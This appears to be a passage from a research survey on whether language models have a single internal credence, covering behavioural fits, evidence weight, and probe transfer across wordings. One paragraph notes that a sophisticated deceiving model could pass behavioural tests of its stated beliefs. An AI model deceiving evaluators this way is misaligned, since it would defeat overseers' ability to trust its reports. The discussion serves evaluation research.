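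Predicting held-out answers would expose a fit like that. But one number can also merge two real traits, which is harder to notice. *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (2024) gives the example of a test with one mathematics question and one reading question. Suppose we divide a scale into quarters. We place people who can answer neither question in the first quarter, those who can answer only the mathematics question in the second, those who can answer both in the third, and those who can answer only the reading question in the fourth. A person's position predicts both answers perfectly, but a higher position doesn't mean more of anything. This works only because success at mathematics rises along the scale and then falls. In a language model, the two traits might be a belief about the patient and a readiness to gamble.

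Requiring the answers to be independent given z doesn't solve the problem. Suppes and Zanotti's *When are probabilistic explanations possible* (1981) proves that a hidden variable with this property exists whenever two-valued answers have a joint probability distribution, and any complete table of recorded answers gives one. *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (2013) repeats an older warning that such a model can never be falsified if the hidden variable has enough levels.

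Increasing response functions make the model testable. Holland and Rosenbaum (1985), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models IRT*, show that, together with independence, they imply a strong form of positive dependence among the answers. The simplest consequence, which Ligtvoet (2022), in *Incomplete Tests of Conditional Association for the Assessment of Model Assumptions*, describes as a routine check in test theory, is that no two answers have a negative covariance. If X₁ and X₂ are independent given z, then

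cov(X₁, X₂) = cov(f₁(z), f₂(z)) ≥ 0

because two functions that both rise with z can't move in opposite directions. So if a model recommended screening mainly for the patients on whom it refused the bet, no single credence could explain both decisions.

### How well one number predicts the answers

Smolin and Wilder measure success with the concordance index, which extends AUROC from yes-or-no answers to graded ones. For highly capable models, the index was about .8 to .95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Less capable models scored much lower. Their chance of saying yes rose only weakly and noisily with z, while the strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a threshold value of z.

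Smolin and Wilder also fitted a model with a second hidden number, which might have captured something like a readiness to act that is separate from belief. In all 27 combinations of language model and domain, its predictions were nearly identical to those from one number. More flexible response functions made no difference either. With about 100 test cases per combination, these tests could have missed a small second component, but they should have detected a large one that affected these answers.

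They also tested whether the predictions transfer to forms of decision that the fit had never included. For this they used the same α and β for all three forms and let the decision depend on how far z lies from the threshold τ that the prompt implies:

log-odds(yes) = α + β × (log-odds(z) − log-odds(τ))

They fitted this on two forms and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, AUROC stayed close to 1 and explained variance was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Weaker models lost much more accuracy. Their thresholds depended on the form of the problem, and they often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule. A realist can accept this difference because it is in the response functions, not the credences.

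For the best models, the single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. It may still leave out some of the model's information. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations, across four medical tasks. If a stated probability sums up all the evidence behind a decision, the decision should not help predict whether the patient is ill once the probability is known. But it did help in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding the decision to a forecast of the illness reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for the others, though for two of those three the average could be due to chance.

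Noise could produce this result even if no second belief drives the decisions. The stated probability and the decision may both be noisy readings of the same credence, in which case the two together give more information about it than either does alone. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this explanation. When they conditioned on the z inferred from all sixteen answers, little information remained in the decisions of highly capable models, below 5% on their measure.

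Yamin and colleagues also changed the request by telling the model that its probability would be scored by squared error. For DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, this moved the stated probability about as much as repeating the original request did. Llama 4 Scout's stated probability moved much more.

Finally, Smolin and Wilder asked whether the number belongs to the model or to a particular line of reasoning. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about each of 30 cases per domain five separate times, and gave five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from differences between the reasoning texts. Answers that followed the same text also generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different texts. A realist could say that reasoning changes the credence, as new considerations would in a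 person, but then the single value belongs to one run of the model after it has reasoned, not to the model's weights.

### How much evidence a belief is worth

All sixteen prompts ask about the case as it stands, and none adds new evidence to see how the answer changes. *Same Answer, Different Future* does this with a coin whose rate of heads is unknown. If an ideal observer initially considers every rate equally likely and then sees k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

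p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

The first observer has seen one head in two tosses and estimates 2/4. The second has seen twenty heads in forty and estimates 21/42, so both say .5. Both then see sixteen more tosses, twelve of them heads. The first has now seen 13 heads in 18 tosses and moves to 14/20, or .70. The second has seen 32 in 56 and moves only to 33/58, or .57.

The paper calls the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To measure weight, the researchers vary the share of heads in the old evidence, π, and in sixteen new tosses, κ, and fit

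prediction = c + aπ + Sκ

The weight is then w = 16 × a/S. For the ideal observer, a is n/(n + 18) and S is 16/(n + 18), so w equals n. After 64 tosses, a should be .78 and S about .20. A model with an a of .57 and an S of .35 after 64 tosses has a w of about 26, the weight the ideal observer would give to 26 tosses.

The nine open-weight models received the 64 tosses either as a record, which lists every outcome, or as a summary, which states the number of heads and tails. They answered one of two questions: how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, or how probable heads is on the next toss. The evidence is the same in both forms, and the two questions have the same answer, so an ideal observer would score 64 throughout. These are the weights for four of the models:

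| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, 64 observations were worth 20 to 53 when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary, and larger models came no closer to 64. Differences in the current answer don't explain this. When a record and a summary had produced nearly the same answer to the next-toss question, the same sixteen tosses moved the summary's answer 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the record's in four of the six models the researchers ran locally. In Qwen3.8-27B, the tosses moved the record's answer 2.5 times as far as the summary's.

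The discrepancy almost disappeared when models reasoned before answering. In the three models tested this way, 64 observations were worth 58 to 67 in either form. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion. They sometimes miscounted a record, and their answer then usually matched the wrong count. Qwen3.8-27B answered according to its written count in 179 of the 183 cases where the written and true counts would give different answers.

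Some proprietary models did better than the open ones. Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 observations a weight of 58 to 64 with its reasoning mode switched off, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave them 66, though its reasoning can't be switched off. GPT-6 Sol was close for records, at 67 to 72, but gave summaries only 39 to 49. Only these models' replies are available, so it isn't clear whether they compute the weight in the answer itself or in hidden steps before it.

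The researchers also used steering to install an answer directly. They took the average difference between activations after records with 75% heads and after records with 25% heads, and added it once near the end of a sixteen-toss record. This shifted the prediction about as much as a real difference in the record would. After sixteen new tosses, Llama-3.1-8B kept at most 12% of the installed shift and Qwen3-8B at most 24%, compared with 42% and 43% for a shift that came from real tosses. A neutral passage of the same length, about a town library, left the installed shift in place, so the loss came from the new tosses rather than the added length. In Qwen3.8-27B, the installed shift lasted at least as well as one from real tosses. The other three local models had no suitable prediction to test.

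*Same Answer, Different Future* proposes that models work out how much evidence they have seen from the text each time they answer, rather than storing it. A steered answer is easily undone because the text contains no tosses to support it. In another test, the researchers hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from everything that came after the record. Llama-3.1-8B kept 34% of the record's influence on its current prediction and 29% of the record's weight, even though it had processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view. This supports the proposal, but only for one small model.

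### Why both findings can hold

The observer who saw one head in two tosses and the one who saw twenty in forty would accept the same bets on the next toss, state the same probability, and answer any other question about it the same way. One number would be enough to summarize each of them. Their answers would differ only after they saw new evidence. Smolin and Wilder's prompts never add evidence, so a second hidden number representing weight would not have helped predict the answers. Its failure to improve their model therefore doesn't show that weight is absent or the same in every case.

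Another difference is that Smolin and Wilder's models always reasoned before answering, while most results in *Same Answer, Different Future* come from direct answers. Without reasoning, even a model's current predictions can disagree with each other. After a record of 64 tosses, the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to heads as the next outcome rose by .74 for each unit increase in the share of heads, but its stated estimate rose by only .02. When a source told it the rate instead, the probability rose by .01 and the stated estimate by .99. One number can't summarize both responses, and the paper concludes that its smaller models have at best one degree of belief for each way of measuring it.

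For capable models that reason before answering, a single number summarizes their current answers about a case well. This is evidence against the model having a separate value for each prompt, at least if those values would rank the cases very differently. That may be enough for an interpretationist, but a realist needs one internal state that produces the answers, and these experiments can't show that there is one.

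Suppose a model had sixteen separate procedures, one for each prompt, and each estimated the risk of kidney disease well from the patient's age, diabetes and blood pressure. The answers would agree because all the procedures use the same profile, even if they shared no internal value. Agreement would also rise with capability, because better procedures would come closer to the same correct risk. We could check for this by inferring z from one model's answers and using it to predict another's. If that worked almost as well as predicting the first model's own answers, z would reflect the patient more than the model's internal state.

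Yamin and colleagues prove a more general limit. Researchers who see only stated probabilities, decisions and outcomes, and who assume nothing about the model's preferences, can test only whether decisions carry extra information about the truth and whether they shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. A sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass both tests, and Yamin and colleagues describe passing as closer to a failure to falsify the reported belief than to proof that the model holds it.

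Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state. They suggest that researchers can use behavioural results to decide what to look for inside the model. For example, a value of z inferred from many answers could serve as the label for a probe, and it would be less noisy than any single stated confidence.

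## Evidence from probes: whether one direction works across wordings

Researchers usually train probes on labels that are easier to collect than a value inferred from many answers. In the standard method, which *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) describes, the label is whether the model's response is correct. Other probes predict whether a statement in the prompt is true. Only a few predict the model's own uncertainty. For example, the probe in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) learns to predict a label based on semantic entropy, which is high when the model's sampled answers differ in meaning and low when they agree.

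Truth and correctness are imperfect substitutes for a credence, especially where the model believes something false. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from TruthfulQA, a dataset of 817 questions about common misconceptions. In Qwen2-7B, P(True) separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of .48, while a simple classifier on the activations reached .93. Cho and colleagues explain that the model confidently asserts the misconceptions, so its outputs reflect what it believes rather than what is correct. If so, the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers on this dataset can't represent the credence behind the model's reports. On three ordinary question sets, both methods scored above .9, so a correctness probe may be a fair substitute for a confidence probe there.

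### The transfer test

To test whether a direction works across wordings, a researcher divides the questions into two groups. They run the model on one group under wording A and train a probe on the activations. They then freeze the probe's weights and apply it to the other group under wording B. Write AUROC(A→B) for the score of a probe trained under A and tested under B. The drop from AUROC(A→A) to AUROC(A→B) is the sum of two losses:

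readability loss = AUROC(A→A) − AUROC(B→B)

direction loss = AUROC(B→B) − AUROC(A→B)

Readability loss means that the label is harder to predict under wording B, even for a probe trained on B. Direction loss means that the information is present under B but the probe trained on A doesn't detect it. Suppose a probe trained on A scores .90 under A and .70 under B. If a probe trained on B also scores only .72 under B, the readability loss is .18 and the direction loss is .02, so the wordings could still share a direction. Without the probe trained on B, the researcher couldn't tell this case from one where the direction from A fails under B.

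All these scores must come from questions that the probe was not trained on in any wording. A Llama-3.1-8B activation has 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe with that many weights can fit almost any labels, even random ones, for a thousand questions. A paraphrase of a training question tends to produce an activation close to the original, so the probe can return the label it memorized. A high score would then show only that paraphrases produce similar activations. Zolfaghari (2026) found a version of this problem in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. Some test activations were exact or near copies of training activations, and probes scored almost perfectly even in a control that should have been uninformative. The remedy was to put all copies in the same group.

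Another control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again, which should give an AUROC of about .5. In Zolfaghari's experiments it gave .495 to .500. But shuffling labels one by one doesn't detect copied questions, because the copies then get different labels. The control can detect them only if all copies of a question get the same shuffled label.

A model with random weights can also serve as a control. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained probes to recognize true statements about animals. The probes' AUROC was between .50 and .58, compared with 1.0 with the trained model, so the probes could not have learned to separate true statements from false ones without the trained model's representations.

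None of these controls shows whether the words of the prompt alone would have been enough. That requires a surface baseline, which the researcher trains under A and tests under B just like the probe. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the baseline's score the floor and the best score possible from the full input the ceiling. The probe's contribution is the share of the distance between them that it covers:

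share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg compared earlier probes by Marks and Tegmark, which were trained to tell true statements from false ones, with a baseline that used only short strings of letters and words. On two datasets that compare the sizes of numbers, the baseline predicted truth with 97% to 99% accuracy. A probe trained and tested within those datasets therefore shows little, even if it is accurate. On statements about Spanish words and their English translations, however, the baseline was right only 49% of the time, while the probes were right 97% of the time. With a ceiling of 1, the probes achieved (.97 − .49)/(1 − .49), or 94%, of the possible improvement over the baseline.

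So a good transfer score can be stronger evidence than a higher score within one dataset, provided the words that predicted the label under A no longer predict it under B. This depends on how much the rewording changes.

### Paraphrases

Cho and colleagues tested probes on paraphrases that differ very little from one another. The probes predict whether an answer that the researchers supplied is correct. For each TruthfulQA question, they took one correct and one incorrect answer and presented each on its own and after each of four fixed phrases, such as "To be precise" and "Simply put", which gave 8,170 texts for Qwen2-7B. They then projected the activations onto the few dimensions that varied most with correctness. Variance between correct and incorrect answers was 17.4 times the variance between the five forms of the same answer. Part of this ratio results from choosing dimensions for their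 relation to correctness.

They also trained a probe on the original answers and tested it on paraphrased answers to new questions, where its AUROC was .926. On new questions in the original wording, the probe for the same model and layer scored about .94, so the added phrases lowered AUROC by only about .01, which is within the noise. They report a 7.2% loss because they compare .926 with .998, the probe's score on its own training data. The rest of that drop is ordinary overfitting.

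However, the test is easy to pass. The probe reads the last token, and the fixed phrases all come before the answer, whose wording stays the same. Any words in the original answers that predicted the label would still predict it in the paraphrases. Cho and colleagues found that answer length predicts correctness with an AUROC of only .54, but a baseline that used the answer's words might do better. They also never reworded the questions. The result shows that adding a stock phrase before an answer doesn't disrupt the probe, but showing that one direction works across wordings would require much more.

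Zolfaghari did reword the questions, and the probes almost completely failed. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models (1.4 to 9 billion parameters), one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Linear probes distinguished the activations of the two versions with an AUROC of at least .9997. Zolfaghari then reworded 106 other questions in three ways: replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating the question into another language and back. AUROC fell to between .52 and .59.

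Zolfaghari reads this as evidence that the direction depends on how a question is phrased, but two other results suggest that something besides the phrasing had changed. First, in four of the five models, the same probes scored .99 or higher on exam questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and those questions differ from the training questions far more than a paraphrase does. Second, the kind of paraphrase hardly mattered. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were .587, .593 and .579. Zolfaghari mentions that the original computing environment was lost, so the fine-tuned models in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings from those in the main experiment. If so, a probe that relied on details of the fine-tuning could fail on any question, reworded or not.

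There is evidence that probes can reliably detect such details. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes could tell those apart too, with an AUROC of .99 to 1.00. The direction separating them was almost at right angles to the one separating the honest and dishonest versions, so the two signals are largely distinct. Still, the probe in the paraphrase test was trained to recognize which version of a model had processed the text. In the original models, where there was only one version, the same method gave an AUROC of .72 to .84, which is probably closer to how well a probe can read correctness from the activations. A failure of the probe on paraphrases is therefore weak evidence about how a model represents correctness, and even weaker evidence about its confidence.

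### Translations

Probes seem to transfer better across translations, although translation changes almost every word of a question. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) trained linear probes on French questions to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, then tested them on five other languages with no further training. The table shows AUROC for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of short factual questions, with probes that read the last token of the answer. I calculated the third column from the differences the paper reports.

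| Test language | French probe | Probe trained on the test language | Direction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | .82 | .82 | none |
| Spanish | .82 | .83 | .01 |
| Russian | .80 | .79 | −.01 |
| English | .70 | .78 | .08 |
| Polish | .73 | .82 | .09 |
| Japanese | .64 | .87 | .23 |

For Spanish and Russian, the direction trained on French works as well as one trained on the language itself. A probe trained on Japanese predicts correctness in Japanese better than a probe trained on French does in French, so the readability loss is negative and the whole drop comes from the direction. Token confidence, which needs no training, reached .81 on the same Japanese answers. On the other dataset, which Kyriakou and colleagues made from translated MMLU questions, the direction loss was between .03 and .08 for all five languages, including Japanese.

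A surface baseline is unlikely to explain the Russian result, because French and Russian use different alphabets. Question difficulty could explain part of it, because a hard question tends to be hard in any language, so a probe that detects difficulty would transfer well. Even at the last token of the question, before the model had answered, the probe scored .67 to .72 in every language except Japanese, where it scored .57.

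Both datasets also contain the same questions in every language. A strict test has to keep all translations of a question on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, the probe may predict the label of a Russian question from the label of the French version it was trained on. The two labels would often match, but not always, because the model answers separately in each language and is right less often in some. On MKQA, Qwen3 8B answered 18% of the French questions correctly but 12% of the Japanese ones.

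The probe's ranking of the answers transferred better than its confidence scale. Kyriakou and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between the probe's confidence and the actual share of correct answers. On the translated MMLU questions it was .16 in French and .42 in Russian, even though the AUROC in Russian was still .72. The model was right on only 22% of the Russian questions, so most of that error must be overconfidence. The French probe's weights still ranked the Russian answers fairly well, but its constant b no longer fitted. This doesn't count against a shared direction, which doesn't require a shared value.

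### Negation and the choice of layer

Negation is a useful test, though not a paraphrase, because it keeps most of the words and reverses the truth. Bao and colleagues trained probes for truth on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negations of the same facts. This overlap in wording would normally inflate the score, but here it lowers the score if the probe relies on it. A probe that had learned to associate Paris and France with true sentences would also classify "Paris is not in France" as true, and its AUROC would fall below .5.

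Probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported on negated sentences came from the model, not the probe. But they counted any AUROC above .5 as a success, so a probe could succeed and still misjudge a large share of the negated sentences.

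Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that whether a probe works across wordings also depends on the layer. They trained probes for truth at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false negations above true ones. A direction that tracks whether a city and a country belong together, but ignores the word "not", would produce this pattern. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked on negations.

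Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the share was about .38 for the direction that reverses and .1 for the other. At layer 12 both shares were about .33, and in deeper layers the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share. Bao and colleagues had probed their 8-billion-parameter models at layers 12 and 13, where the two directions are still mixed. A deeper layer might have given these models better scores, so lower capability may not be the only reason they did worse than the larger ones.

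### Asking the model for a judgement

Poulis and colleagues then changed the prompt around the statement. The model read the statement either alone or between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". They trained a probe under each condition and compared the two probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for those at right angles. For simple facts, the directions were almost at right angles.

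Cosine similarity alone can exaggerate the difference. If two coordinates of an activation both rise with truth, one probe might use only the first and another only the second. Their directions would be at right angles, yet each probe would work wherever the other did. Transfer scores are better evidence, and here they were mixed. Poulis and colleagues took probes trained on the bare statements and tested them on statements under the instruction. For simple facts and negations, the probes lost a lot of accuracy at some layers and kept most of it at others. The loss was large at every layer for statements that require counting, such as how many cities in a list are in Germany, and moderate for arithmetic.

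The rotation doesn't seem to come from the wording of the instruction. Poulis and colleagues asked for a judgement in four ways. One prompt asked whether the statement was "TRUE or FALSE", and another asked whether the model was able to evaluate it. The directions under all four prompts were closely aligned, even though the expected reply changed from "true" to "yes". This supports a shared direction, because the prompts are real rewordings of one request.

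Poulis and colleagues found that the cue "Answer:" affected the direction more than the question did. When they kept the question and removed the cue, the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. Prompts of the same length that kept the cue but asked for no judgement, such as "Read the following sentence", also rotated the direction, but less. One explanation is that the model starts to compute a verdict only when the text calls for a reply, and that the probe then detects this verdict rather than what the model represented while processing the statement. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, the bare statement and the request for a judgement are different tasks rather than two wordings of one question.

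The instruction also improved transfer in some cases. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly to simple facts when the model saw only the statement, but reached an average AUROC of .96 when the model was also instructed to judge it. Asking for a judgement can therefore make the directions for different subjects more similar to each other, even as it makes them less similar to the directions for bare statements. The effect varies with the model family. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly between counting and simple facts.

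### When the information itself gets weaker

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured readability loss rather than the direction loss discussed so far. The researchers reworded true and false statements, then trained and tested their probes on the reworded versions. If a rewording had only rotated the direction, a probe trained on the reworded statements would have found the new direction and scored as well as before.

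The researchers trained more than 2,000 probes for truth, using ten models from four families and four datasets. They added typos and stray punctuation to the statements, negated them, machine-translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "In France, Paris is." They compared these changes on one scale using perplexity, the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is high for text to which the model assigns low probability. They fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity, where a slope of 0 would mean that unusual wording does not lower AUROC.

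The slopes were negative. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a set of simple true and false statements, all the methods started at .96 or higher. The slopes were between −.43 and −.46 for the linear and non-linear probes, and −.64 for P(True). The decline was about as steep for questions the model answers correctly in a standard test as for the full set, so it isn't limited to facts the model doesn't know.

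The size of a slope means little outside its own comparison. For the non-linear probe on MMLU, Haller and colleagues report a slope of −1.76 when comparing datasets, but −.53 when comparing all questions with the correctly answered ones. Slopes can still be ranked within a comparison. Among the models, Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest decline (−1.53) and Gemma-3 4B the flattest (−.07). Bao and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size for negation, but they measured whether a direction carries over, while Haller and colleagues measured how much information a new probe could still extract.

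The non-linear probe lost almost no performance when Haller and colleagues trained it on negated statements, although earlier probes of this kind had failed to generalize from affirmative statements to negated ones. True and false negations are therefore easy to separate, but not necessarily along the direction that separates true and false affirmative statements.

A probe's lower score on a reworded statement doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents the statement less well. Garg illustrates this with small transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies, a task where the best possible score can be calculated. When Garg changed the data, a probe's R² fell from .64 to .40, but the best possible score also fell, from .82 to .47, and the floor rose from .01 to .09. The probe covered 78% of the range between the floor and the best possible score before the change,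 and 82% after it. The data had become less informative, but the representation still captured about the same share of the information available.

The same could happen with heavy typos. If they garble the name of a city, no reader can tell whether the statement is true. Machine translation can also make a true statement false while its label stays the same. This might explain why translation sharply lowered AUROC in Haller and colleagues' data without raising perplexity, while Kyriakou and colleagues, who used mostly human translations, found a usable signal in every language. The results for Yoda's word order are harder to explain this way, because it keeps all the words and human readers understand it easily. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that their changes are not natural paraphrases, which they say are difficult to generate automatically without changing the meaning. Their results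 are therefore better evidence about odd text than about ordinary paraphrases, such as two common ways of asking for the capital of France.

### Training on more than one wording

A probe trained on a narrow dataset may pick up whatever separates the labels in that dataset. Cho and colleagues' probes for correctness, when trained on TruthfulQA alone, had average AUROCs of only .39 to .66 on three other datasets. Probes trained on each of those datasets did much better, at least in the larger models, so most of the loss came from the direction learned from TruthfulQA. On HaluEval, which has a different format, the TruthfulQA probes scored .18 to .47, worse than guessing. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached .99, and its direction was almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA direction.

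Training on more varied data helped probes transfer. When Cho and colleagues trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth, the average AUROC rose to between .73 and .91 for five models trained to follow instructions, but it barely rose for three small GPT-2 models without such training. Bao and colleagues had similar success with truth probes trained on simple statements, both affirmative and negated, about all six of their topics. These probes also worked on exam and trivia questions, and they ranked exam answers better than probes trained on the exam questions. Filtering a model's sampled trivia answers with one of these probes kept 80% of the answers and raised accuracy from 55% to 64%.

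The source of an answer can matter more than its wording. On multiple-choice questions, Cho and colleagues' method had an AUROC of .957 when they supplied the answer to Qwen2-7B, but only .688 when the model chose its own. Part of this drop may be because the model's own mistakes are harder to detect, since they are usually answers it found plausible, while a wrong answer supplied by a researcher may be easy to reject.

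Broad training also makes success easier to misread. Suppose a model stores its confidence z along a vector u of length 1 under wording A, and along a vector v of length 1 under wording B, with u and v at right angles. Ignoring everything else in the activation, h is zu under A and zv under B. A probe trained on both wordings can use the weights w = u + v. Then

w · h = (u + v) · zu = z under wording A

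w · h = (u + v) · zv = z under wording B

The probe recovers z perfectly under both wordings, although they share no direction. Under a third wording that encoded confidence along a vector orthogonal to both, it would output 0 for every question. So a probe trained on many phrasings must be tested on a new phrasing and new questions together. Cho and colleagues' tests on held-out datasets meet this standard for correctness across datasets. The equivalent test for realism would use natural paraphrases and take its labels from the model's own confidence.

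## Evidence from repeated measurement: whether a question keeps its internal value

A probe that works across wordings can still give the same question different values under different wordings. If the model has a single credence, the value should stay the same, apart from noise and any shift that a wording applies to all questions alike. AUROC can't show whether the value stays the same, so researchers have to take probe readings for each question under many wordings and compare them within each question.

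### Splitting the variance

Suppose a researcher puts every question in every wording and takes several readings of each combination. Each reading is then a sum of five terms:

reading = overall mean + question + wording + question-by-wording interaction + noise

The interaction is whatever a combination adds beyond the average effects of its question and its wording. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total. Here is an example with invented numbers:

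| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Question | .040 | Some answers get higher values than others, averaged over wordings |
| Wording | .010 | Some wordings raise or lower all values alike |
| Interaction | .020 | A wording raises the value for some questions and lowers it for others |
| Noise | .010 | Repeated readings of one question in one wording differ |

The total is .080. Agreement in absolute value is the share that comes from the questions:

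.040 / (.040 + .010 + .020 + .010) = .50

A uniform shift between wordings does no harm to the ranking of questions, so a more lenient measure leaves the wording variance out:

.040 / (.040 + .020 + .010) = .57

The second figure is also the expected correlation between readings under two different wordings. Two sets of readings under the same wording would correlate at (.040 + .020)/.070, or .86, because they also share the interaction. With a single credence and independent noise, there would be no interaction, and the two correlations would be equal.

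The interaction term therefore counts most against the realist view. A realist can explain the wording term, since a phrase may shift every activation slightly along the probe's direction. Noise may come from the probe, which the researcher has estimated from limited data. Neither explanation accounts for a wording that raises a model's confidence in one answer and lowers it in another. If two questions have average values that differ by .20, the interaction changes that difference under any one wording by a random amount with a standard deviation of √(2 × .020), which is also .20. If these amounts are normally distributed, about 16% of wordings reverse the order of the two questions, even without noise.

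Some interactions are compatible with a shared representation, though. If wording A gives three questions the values .2, .5 and .8 and wording B gives them .35, .5 and .65, the split will show an interaction even though B has only compressed the scale. A researcher should therefore fit an increasing rescaling for each wording first and count only the interaction that remains. A probe may also respond to things other than confidence, such as a topic that one phrasing brings out, so the remaining interaction is evidence about the model's credence only to the extent that the probe measures that credence.

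With a single reading per combination, the interaction and noise terms merge into one term of .030. Separating them takes repeated readings, but running the same text through the model again gives nearly the same activation. The researcher can instead train the probe several times on different samples of questions and treat the disagreement among these probes as noise.

Averaging over wordings can hide a large interaction. In the example, the mean over ten wordings would have a reliability of .040/(.040 + .030/10), or .93. That mean could predict correctness very well, but it would still summarize ten different values rather than measure a single value.

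### Holding the answer fixed

Rewording a question often changes the model's answer, and a model may have good reason to be less confident in a different answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reworded trivia questions for two models and also varied the instructions and sampling settings. With about ten rewordings, 62% of the questions the models first got wrong received a correct answer under at least one new condition. A change of answer may also explain the .163 shift in confidence that Matta and colleagues found between phrasings. They compared the highest confidence that any sampled answer received under each phrasing, and that may not have been the same answer each time. To test realism, researchers should supply the same answer under every wording.

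The number of paraphrases matters too. Kim and colleagues labelled wrong answers by whether any paraphrase corrected them, and needed about ten paraphrases per question before the labels largely matched those from a pool of thirty. This is a guide to how many paraphrases show the range of a model's behaviour, but estimating variance may require a different number.

A method can also pass a robustness test by being uninformative. Xia and colleagues measure robustness as one minus the average standard deviation of a question's confidence across prompts, with the meaning of the answer held constant. They tested ten methods, two of them probes, and found most of them robust. But a method that always gave the same confidence would score a perfect 1. It would fail the variance split, because it would have no variance between questions.

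The split can't detect a method that tracks only difficulty. Xia and colleagues simulated one that gave every answer to a question the same confidence, based on how hard the question was. It had an AUROC of .83 and perfect stability across equivalent answers, but it couldn't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Words shared by paraphrases could also produce a stable reading. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the probe at the first informative layer did no better than a classifier that used only the prompt's words. A paraphrase usually keeps the name of the person or city, so such a probe could give stable values without detecting anything the model had computed.

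### The same fact in other words

The most direct evidence on probed values comes from a 2024 survey by Mahaut and colleagues, which tested models that are now old. They took statements such as "Victor Hugo was born in France" and made false versions by swapping in another country. For each of eight models, ranging from 7 to 47 billion parameters, they trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations at layer 24. One of the eight, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, also wrote ten paraphrases of each statement, of which about eight on average passed an automatic check for equivalent meaning.

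Many facts kept nearly the same probed value in every paraphrase. For others, the standard deviation across paraphrases reached .5. On a scale from 0 to 1, eight readings can vary that much only if about half are near 0 and half near 1, so the probe classified the same fact as true in some wordings and false in others. A few facts reached .7, which is possible only with two readings, one at each end of the scale. Mahaut and colleagues conclude that these models are too sensitive to how a claim is worded. Falcon-7B-instruct had the least stable values, and Mistral-7B was among the most stable.

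Yet the probe's overall performance hardly depended on the wording. Mahaut and colleagues scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, measures how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones. Across ten sets of paraphrases, each with a different version of every statement, the scores of all the methods they compared varied by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Both results can hold if the probe misreads about the same number of facts in each set, but different facts. The probe would then have passed a transfer test even though the facts it misread changed with the wording.

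It is harder to determine how much of this instability comes from the model. The probe was trained on one phrasing of each relation, so it might give a wrong value for an unusual sentence that the model processed correctly. Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning in ways the automatic check missed. Each fact also had its own paraphrases, so the data can't separate a uniform shift across facts from an interaction between wording and fact. Still, a uniform shift is an unlikely explanation, because the values for many facts barely change while others move from one end of the scale to the other.

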